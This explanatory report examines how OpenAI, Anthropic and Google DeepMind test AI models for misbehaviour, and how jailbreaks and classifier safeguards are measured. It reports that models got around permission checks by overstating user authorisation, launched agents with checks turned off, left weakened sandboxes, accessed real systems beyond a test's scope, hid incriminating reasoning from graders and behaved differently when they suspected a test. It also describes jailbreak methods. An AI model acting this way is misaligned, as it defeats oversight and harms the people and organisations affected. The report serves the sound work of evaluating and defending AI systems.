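OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools. When the tested model issues a command, the second model writes the response that the real system would probably have given. It can consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is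 about what guessing would produce.

The researchers used roughly 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the rates of bad behaviour were close to the real ones. GPT-5.5, which had not yet been released, did worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

The original session is less useful when the new model takes a very different path, which is presumably more likely when the model is much more capable. The simulated tools also probably could not reproduce a security hole that nobody knew about. OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that tests should match real tasks in length and variety, and replays of older, shorter sessions would not do that.

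### What past conversations leave out

A replay assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. This held reasonably well for the GPT-5 series, where each model replaced a similar one in the same product. The assumption is weaker for a new kind of product. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI added a section on "dots" to the Astra system card. These always-on agents probably had little closely matching traffic to replay. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. For gradual changes in use, they suggest sampling the most recent conversations.

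The old model's replies can also steer a conversation. A new model that flatters its users a little more in each reply might lead them into conversations unlike the old ones, and a test of one reply would miss this. OpenAI reports that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in early experiments. Switching from GPT-5.2's conversations to GPT-5.4's own also changed the simulated rates less than the flaws in the simulation did. These results are decent evidence that the problem is small in ordinary chat, though they come from models that were fairly alike.

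Grader errors can also distort the estimates. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, it would add 10 false cases per 100,000, which is more than the true rate of several behaviours on OpenAI's list. OpenAI uses the same grader before and after launch, so the forecast may look accurate despite a consistent error. Similarly, if the grader cannot detect some kind of deception, both counts will omit it.

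OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement may well be real, but some of the drop could be behaviour that became harder to see, because OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning, which graders often depend on. However, the evidence that Astra could evade monitors came largely from tests that told it to do so.

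Privacy also limits the data. OpenAI automatically removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allowed it to use their data to improve its models. For the ChatGPT forecasts, it also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from outside software that calls its models, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses. After a model is released, real traffic can reveal some of what a replay missed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown failures from the way users respond.

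Developers with few users have less to replay. By the 3/p rule, a developer with 10,000 conversations can expect to see only behaviours that occur more often than about once in 3,300 conversations. These developers and outside researchers could use public data instead. OpenAI tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data, which is surprisingly good for conversations that old. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for the six behaviours most closely related to agents' work, such as misstating tool results or claiming to have finished a task.

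## Anthropic: the safety assessment of the Claude models

OpenAI's replays start from real users' conversations, whereas in one of Anthropic's main tests of behaviour, another model makes up the situations. This lets testers examine cases that almost never occur in ordinary use, but it also gives the tested model more opportunity to notice that something is artificial. That matters a lot for Claude Mythos 5.2, which often suspected it was being tested.

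Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. The public again gets Fable, the version with stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

### The policy and the reports written under it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to testing its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the results. It has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released Fable 5.1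 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

The system card supports the decision on whether to release a particular model and with which safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report that covers its models as a group, including some that only its staff use, so it is relevant to internal use and monitoring as well as to releases. The company has published two, in February and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report covered the period to 15 July and disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that Anthropic did not plan to release.

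Between risk reports, each system card mostly explains how the new model changes the latest report's analysis. This saves a lot of work when models come out every few weeks, but a mistake in the risk report can carry over into several system cards.

The August report covers misalignment, the automation of research, and biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd that hacking is not among the main threats. Anthropic does test for hacking and reports the results in its system cards, and it has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union.

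### From early snapshots to the release decision

Unless the system card states otherwise, its results come from the final checkpoint, which Anthropic calls a snapshot. The introduction to the Mythos 5.1 card sets this out, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the introduction did not change meaningfully for 5.2.

Some of the evidence comes from the training process. Anthropic reviewed Mythos 5.1's training records for lying, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), and signs that the model was thinking about how a grader would score it. Such a review can reveal that training is rewarding the wrong thing, which a test of the finished model might miss. Anthropic also has to check that its monitoring would catch a problem. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers red-teaming of the monitors used during reinforcement learning.

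Anthropic next decides whether staff may use the model. It introduced its 24-hour review at this point for Mythos Preview. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of that model's system card, and the company announced the model six weeks later. The review allowed one day of testing before about six weeks of internal use, which is one reason Anthropic has to rely heavily on monitoring. The review seems to have become a regular step, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review process before internal deployment in its discussion of misalignment.

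Monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic thought the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. The low rate is reassuring, though most ordinary tasks probably give a model no reason to get around a permission check.

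Anthropic runs most of the final tests itself, through several specialised groups. The Frontier Red Team studies dangerous capabilities such as hacking. The Alignment team studies how models tend to behave and has also examined incidents after release. Safeguards staff work on protections against misuse, and interpretability researchers study what happens inside the model. A separate team, AI R&D Intel, tracks how much AI is speeding up research. In its assessments, Anthropic says much more about the tests than about how many people run them. Outside testers get versions of the model with and without training against harmful requests, and their findings contribute to the launch decision.

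The biology tests show how much human judgement goes into a decision. In an exercise with Mythos 5.2, participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. However, no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

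Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what higher number would have changed that conclusion, and doubts that this method would reveal a dangerous step in advance. The participants' and graders' figures are also estimates of what people could have done without the model, and such estimates are easy to get wrong.

A model can also score within the range for a threshold without the developer concluding that it has reached that threshold. In a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second level of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but if a developer can set aside a worrying result for such reasons,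 the threshold does not constrain the developer much until a better test is available.

### How an automated behavioural audit works

In an automated behavioural audit, one model tries to draw out bad behaviour from another. Suppose testers want to know whether a coding agent will respect a permission check that has stopped working properly. They give an investigator model a short brief describing the situation and what to look for.

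The investigator writes the tested model's instructions, then plays both the user and the environment. When the tested model runs a command, the investigator makes up the output, such as an error message or the contents of a file, so no real system is at risk. The investigator then adapts to what the tested model does next. For example, if the tested model stops and asks for permission, the investigator might have the user complain about the delay to see whether the model gives in.

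Another model then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as misleading the user, helping with misuse or taking harmful action on its own initiative. Testers repeat the process over many briefs and compare the scores with those of earlier models. People read a sample of the transcripts to check whether the investigator created a believable situation and whether the grader understood it. Anthropic has also publicly released Petri, a tool for such audits.

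On this audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic found that it was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify, but less likely than previous models to ignore explicit restrictions or falsely claim to have finished a task. An overall score would not show these differences, and a customer who gives the model access to important systems may care much more about the authorisation problem.

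Like OpenAI's challenging prompts, the audits are deliberately difficult, so they do not show how often a problem will occur in real use. They also cover only the situations that someone described beforehand or that the investigator came up with during the audit. If the investigator, grader and tested model are closely related, they might share a blind spot, which is a good reason for people to read some transcripts with low scores as well as the alarming ones.

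### Looking inside the model for signs of test awareness

A transcript shows only the suspicions that the model writes down, and Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning. Anthropic therefore uses interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for suspicions that the model does not express. Researchers identify patterns of internal activity that tend to accompany an idea, such as "this is a test", and then look for those patterns while the model is working.

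cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how this worked for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

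The 43% is the share of transcripts in which awareness of a test influenced a choice the model made. The share with any awareness is probably higher, because a model that noticed the test but carried on as before would get a lower score. The influenced choice might have been harmless, such as commenting that a file looked artificial. The 29% that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview seems to have measured something broader, so comparing the two figures would not show a trend.

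Testers can change a model's internal activity to find out whether its good behaviour depends on awareness of being tested. They run the same scenarios twice, once normally and once while suppressing the patterns associated with tests. If the model misbehaves in 2% of the normal runs and 10% of the altered ones, its awareness probably reduced misbehaviour in the normal runs. Suppressing any pattern might make a model behave worse, so testers also need to suppress unrelated patterns for comparison. Even a careful experiment can miss awareness that the model represents in other ways.

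Anthropic tried this kind of suppression in its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. For Mythos 5.2, cheema argues that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on behaviour. This is a serious gap, because a reader who knows that the model acted on its awareness in 43% of transcripts still cannot tell how much to adjust the audit's results.

### What a rate of 3.1% can show

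Anthropic also tested whether the model would leave a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. It weakened the sandbox and counted the scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives rates of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. It also reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. According to Anthropic, this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

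The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found even more suspicion of being tested. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A simple model gives a sense of how much awareness could matter. Let s be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, and suppose that it never misbehaves in those. If u is the rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing, then:

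(1 − s) × u = 3.1%, so u = 3.1% ÷ (1 − s)

If s were 43%, u would be about 5.4%, which is still low, but if s were 96%, u would be about 78%. These are illustrations rather than estimates, because neither value of s comes from the sandbox test. They show that the 3.1% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model was suspicious in that test.

The same approach applies to the improvement since Mythos 5. Suppose that Mythos 5, which misbehaved 39% of the time, never suspected a test, and that Mythos 5.2 would misbehave just as often when it suspected nothing. Mythos 5.2 would then have to be suspicious in about 92% of scenarios to bring its rate down to 3.1%. The 43% from the audits is far too low to explain the drop, but the 96% from the British test is high enough.

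Still, awareness probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. A model that considers that it might be in a test is far from convinced of it, and could still misbehave. Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate in the sandbox, though it showed less awareness in the audits. The low rates are decent evidence that the newer models are better behaved in situations like these, but weak evidence that Mythos 5.2 would leave a real sandbox only about 3% of the time.

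A model that believes it is being tested could also behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A model may be less careful when it believes it is in a simulation, so a test that it recognises could overstate or understate how badly it would behave in real use.

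Anthropic found three of these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic came across these while preparing material for METR, and so discovered the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as severe. Developers evidently need to check the records of their tests as well as the scores, since a model can do real damage during a test that appears to have gone normally.

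In a separate incident, AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations. Mythos 5 also had the 39% rate in the weakened sandbox, so the sandbox test seems to track behaviour that matters outside it, at least when the rate is high.

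### How test results enter the risk report

In August, Anthropic formally raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", although it continued to release models. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about hacking tests.

The argument behind the rating resembles a safety case. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It supports the last claim with the results of the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models and evidence about training. It separately addresses misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

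If this claim were wrong and a model did have pervasive misalignment that nobody had found, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its protections would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on tests being able to find such misalignment, and the report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

Outside review of this argument has been fairly light. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its board, can also request an external review. Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report and thinks it should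 next time.

### The dispute over how much AI speeds up research

The risk report's section on automated research covers whether AI is speeding up AI development. If it is, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than the company assumes in its safety work. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

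In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

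The public wording was literally consistent with 1.97 but suggested a larger margin. This matters because Anthropic assesses its models partly by whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

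METR also made its own estimate for October. Most of its team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. In the main analysis of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times as high, but other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, calling this a subjective estimate. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, then AI alone makes it about 1.8 times as fast. This division is crude, but it shows how people could accept the overall doubling and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thought the evidence showed that it already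 had.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, replied publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details.

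Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's reports and decided that the model did not trigger the threshold for automated research, which Mowshowitz disputes. The next day, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. That threshold covers expected as well as observed speed-ups, so Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without accepting that its current models had already doubled the pace of progress.

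## Testing guardrails: Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous requests

Anthropic releases its strongest models to the public only as Fable, so these releases depend on Fable's extra guardrails working. The most important of these guardrails are classifiers. Anthropic has published detailed test results for the classifiers it built against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and has repaired similar classifiers for hacking and biology after launch.

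A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's guardrails. A universal jailbreak works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that universal jailbreaks are the main danger. Someone without training would need detailed answers at many steps of making a weapon and could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a method that works only occasionally would help them much less.

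### From a list of rules to a working filter

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content it allows and forbids. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. It includes allowed content so that the classifier doesn't treat all chemistry as dangerous.

A helpful-only model then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Anthropic creates more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks. It also adds harmless questions from contractors. The company then fine-tunes a language model on the labelled examples to estimate how likely a conversation is to be harmful. If a new threat appears, staff can change the list, generate new examples and retrain the model.

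The classifier produces a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system intervenes. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also interrupts more harmless ones. A catch rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

In the 2025 design, one classifier read the user's message before it reached Claude. A second scored Claude's reply at every token and could cut it off. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the reply together with the request, because a reply can look harmless on its own.

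### Attacks by programs and by people

The tests that require the fewest resources use examples that the developer kept out of training. To test its 2025 classifiers, Anthropic set aside 5,681 automatically generated attacks that used methods absent from the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

The 86% attack success rate is high partly because Anthropic had already removed prompts that failed even against a helpful-only model. On a sample of prompts from human testers, the success rate was about 14% without classifiers and 0.5% with them. The classifiers cut successful attacks by a factor of roughly 20 to 30 in both tests, but the success rates depended heavily on which prompts the testers used.

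Automated attacks mostly build on known methods, so Anthropic also pays people to find new ones. To test its first prototype, it ran a bug bounty with the security company HackerOne, offering money for reports of flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They received ten forbidden questions and a description of the system, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got answers to all ten.

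A grading model compared each answer with a helpful-only model's. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as the helpful-only model's, no report succeeded on more than five.

The prototype test mainly showed that the approach could work. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have sold it. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let users keep receiving up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the error. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives this kind of problem as a reason to test protections together as well as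 one at a time.

Anthropic then retrained the classifiers to interrupt fewer harmless conversations. On 5,000 real conversations, the retrained classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It considered the exercise easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough and the company fixed no weaknesses during the week. The grader, a Claude model, refused to grade about 1% of the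 submissions.

The table compares three generations.

| | Prototype | Updated version, February 2025 | Version of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | about 183 | 339 | not reported |
| Estimated hours of attack | 4,720 | 3,700 | 1,736 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | none | one | none |
| Attack success | 14% without classifiers, 0.5% with | 86% without, 4.4% with | one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts |
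| Refusals of ordinary traffic | about 44% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Added computing | high | 23.7% | about 1% |

The 2026 version clearly uses much less compute, but how much it reduced refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own implementation of the older design on real traffic, it refused only 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third.

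The evidence that the 2026 version is harder to break is weaker than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues counted a flaw as serious if one method got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 such flaws in 695,000 attempts on the older design, and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. If the new design were no better, testers would have found about 3.7 flaws on average in that many attempts. The chance of finding one or none would then be:

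(1 + 3.7) × e^(−3.7) ≈ 12%

An improvement is still the most likely explanation, especially since the new design fixes known weaknesses, but luck could account for the difference.

### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous conversations are rare, so even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

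- Correct flags: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False alarms: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 95 ÷ 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

Catching all 100 dangerous conversations would raise that share only to about 1%. Halving the rate of false alarms would nearly double it, to 1.9%.

A developer's reasonable options for responding to a flag therefore depend on how much harm a mistake causes. Fable passes flagged requests to a less capable model, which is annoying for 10,000 users but tolerable. If the company closed an account after every flag, it would almost always be punishing someone innocent. Repeated flags are better evidence, but weaker than they might seem, because false alarms are concentrated among certain users, such as a virologist whose work could set off the filter every working day.

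Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the share of conversations a classifier flags is a good estimate of its false-alarm rate. Developers can't use ordinary traffic to measure the share of dangerous conversations it catches, because nobody knows how many of the unflagged ones were dangerous. They have to estimate that share from artificial attacks, which may differ from real ones.

### A cheap filter before a costly one

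A careful classifier is expensive to run on every conversation. Developers can save most of that cost by running a cheap filter first and sending only suspicious conversations to the careful classifier. If the cheap filter costs a per conversation, the careful one costs c, and the first passes on a fraction f, then:

average cost = a + f × c

In the first two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first filter used about a third as much compute as the careful second filter and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute was about 0.33c + 0.10c = 0.43c, where c is the compute used by the careful filter. Most of this went to the first filter, so the researchers replaced it with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity the model already produces while writing. The probe uses almost no extra compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, cutting the average to about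 0.055c, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.

The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first filter because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the example of 10 million conversations, suppose the first filter catches 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, or about 500,000. If the careful classifier then correctly flags 96% of the dangerous conversations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the system ends up with 95 correct flags and about 5,000 false alarms, half as many as the single filter produced. The careful classifier runs on only about a twentieth of the traffic.

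The drawback is that a dangerous conversation the first filter misses never reaches the careful classifier. Anthropic therefore set the first filter of its earlier two-stage system to flag the vast majority of known attacks. The 2026 version also combines the two scores for the final decision, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. This works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

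### Repair and retest after launch

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it relied on classifiers to block hacking requests. It deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless as a "safety margin", so that someone who got slightly past the classifier would still reach only harmless material. Puresource News reported that more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak, and that at least 95% of early sessions never switched to an older model.

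Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, all of them could produce the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic therefore concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparing models this way is a sensible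 way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

The repair took less than three weeks but increased false alarms in ordinary coding. The 99% figure covers only the technique in the report, so it is weak evidence about variations on that technique. Retraining can also change how a classifier treats other requests, so a developer should repeat the wider tests as well as the one that failed.

In August Anthropic fixed the opposite problem, a classifier that blocked too much. At Fable 5's launch, it blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about health. Staff rewrote the constitution with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to another model on biology questions. The company says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful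 requests and professional research that could be misused, but it gives no figure. Without one, readers can't tell how much of the drop came from greater accuracy and how much from greater leniency.

Anthropic also seems to have made its classifiers for hacking interrupt less often with little loss of protection. With Claude Opus 5, they interrupted 5% of one benchmark instead of 42%, and Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that measures of resistance to attack changed little. OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol never interrupted that benchmark.

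### Results with and without guardrails

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report the results of dangerous-capability tests run both before and after they add guardrails. The earlier results indicate what the guardrails have to block, and the later ones indicate whether they block it. A developer needs both before it relaxes the guardrails or trains a stronger model.

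Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI illustrated this with four models. Two of them, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, each answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two models would have looked equally risky on a test of knowledge alone. The researchers had no access to versions without guardrails, so they measured knowledge with questions harmless enough for the models to answer, which is only a rough substitute for testing unguarded versions.

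One paper found that, at the time, OpenAI had reported safety test results both with and without guardrails for o1. Anthropic had reported only results without guardrails for Claude 3.5, and Google had reported only results with guardrails for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1.

Anthropic's practice has improved considerably since then. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic states whether each test used Mythos 5 or the more heavily guarded Fable 5. Readers can compare the two directly on hacking. For other tests, Anthropic chose one or the other depending on the context, so many results still cover only one of them.

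Fable 5's low hacking scores come from benchmarks, which measure how well the classifiers detect ordinary hacking tasks. An attacker would disguise the request, so the system card also needs results from people trying to break the safeguards. It includes such tests, and Anthropic concludes from them that breaking the hacking safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

Getting past a guardrail can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with the other. Besides the results with and without guardrails, the most informative third figure would therefore be the model's capability after a successful jailbreak, which should lie between those two results.

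### How much a failed attack proves

A red-teaming exercise shows only what those testers found in the time they had. For example, nobody in Anthropic's bug bounty broke the first two-stage system with a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The testing also leaves a lot of room for undiscovered flaws. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate per hour. If they find none in 1,736 hours, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ 1,736, or about one in 580 hours, by the same arithmetic as for rare failures in replayed conversations. A team of ten working full time would put in that many hours in about a week and a half. This rate is a cautious upper limit, not an estimate, but it assumes that every hour of testing is equally productive, and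 an hour from a leading expert is probably worth many from a newcomer.

Willison objected to the goal of the 2025 bounty, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. In a partial answer to this objection, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed response at each step of a project. If the project had ten independent steps and needed a detailed response at every one, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This reasoning is much less reassuring if the attacker is a trained chemist who is stuck on a single step.

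Anthropic says it doesn't rely on classifiers alone. It also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. If one layer missed 5% of attacks and a second, independent layer missed 20%, 1% would get through both. In practice the share would be higher, because an attack that gets past one layer is more likely to get past another. Extra layers help most when they use different information, such as a user's behaviour over several weeks.

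Anthropic also aims to fix jailbreaks quickly. It has opened a new bug bounty for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale to rank reports by urgency. The scale is based on how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

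A developer can fix a jailbreak quickly only if it controls the model, which rules out open-weight models. The developer also has to learn about the jailbreak, and a criminal has no reason to report one. For hacking, a fix can still prevent most of the damage if the attacker needs the model's help over a long period. It does much less for biological weapons, because the attacker keeps any instructions obtained before the fix.

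## Google DeepMind and Microsoft: test teams kept apart from model builders

Anthropic runs most of its tests through its own specialised groups. Google DeepMind and Microsoft also rely heavily on their own staff, but give part of the work to people outside the team that builds the model. Google DeepMind does this mainly to keep its measurements reliable, by hiding test questions from the builders. Microsoft has a central group that moves from product to product, testing each by attacking it.

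### Development and assurance evaluations

In its documentation for developers, Google divides safety tests into development evaluations and assurance evaluations. A model's builders run development evaluations throughout training and fine-tuning to see how close the model is to its launch criteria and whether a fix has worked. The tests are public benchmarks and hostile prompts aimed at a particular policy, such as the one on hate speech. The builders change something, rerun the tests and keep the change if the score improves, a process Google called "hill-climbing" in its first Gemini report, reprinted by HackerNoon.

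A group outside the model development team runs the assurance evaluations, usually at the end of a training run or another important milestone. The results go to the people who review the model and make decisions about it. Google strictly controls who can use the test material, and the group passes only high-level insights back to the builders. It might tell them that the model handles questions about self-harm worse in Spanish than in English, but not which questions it asked. The builders then have to write their own examples and fix the general problem.

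Builders who could see the test prompts might fix only the model's answers to those prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 200 test prompts, a failure rate of 10%. The builders train it on better answers to those 20, and its failure rate on the test drops to zero. If the training fixed only half of the harmful answers to similar prompts that users might write, the true failure rate would still be about 5%.

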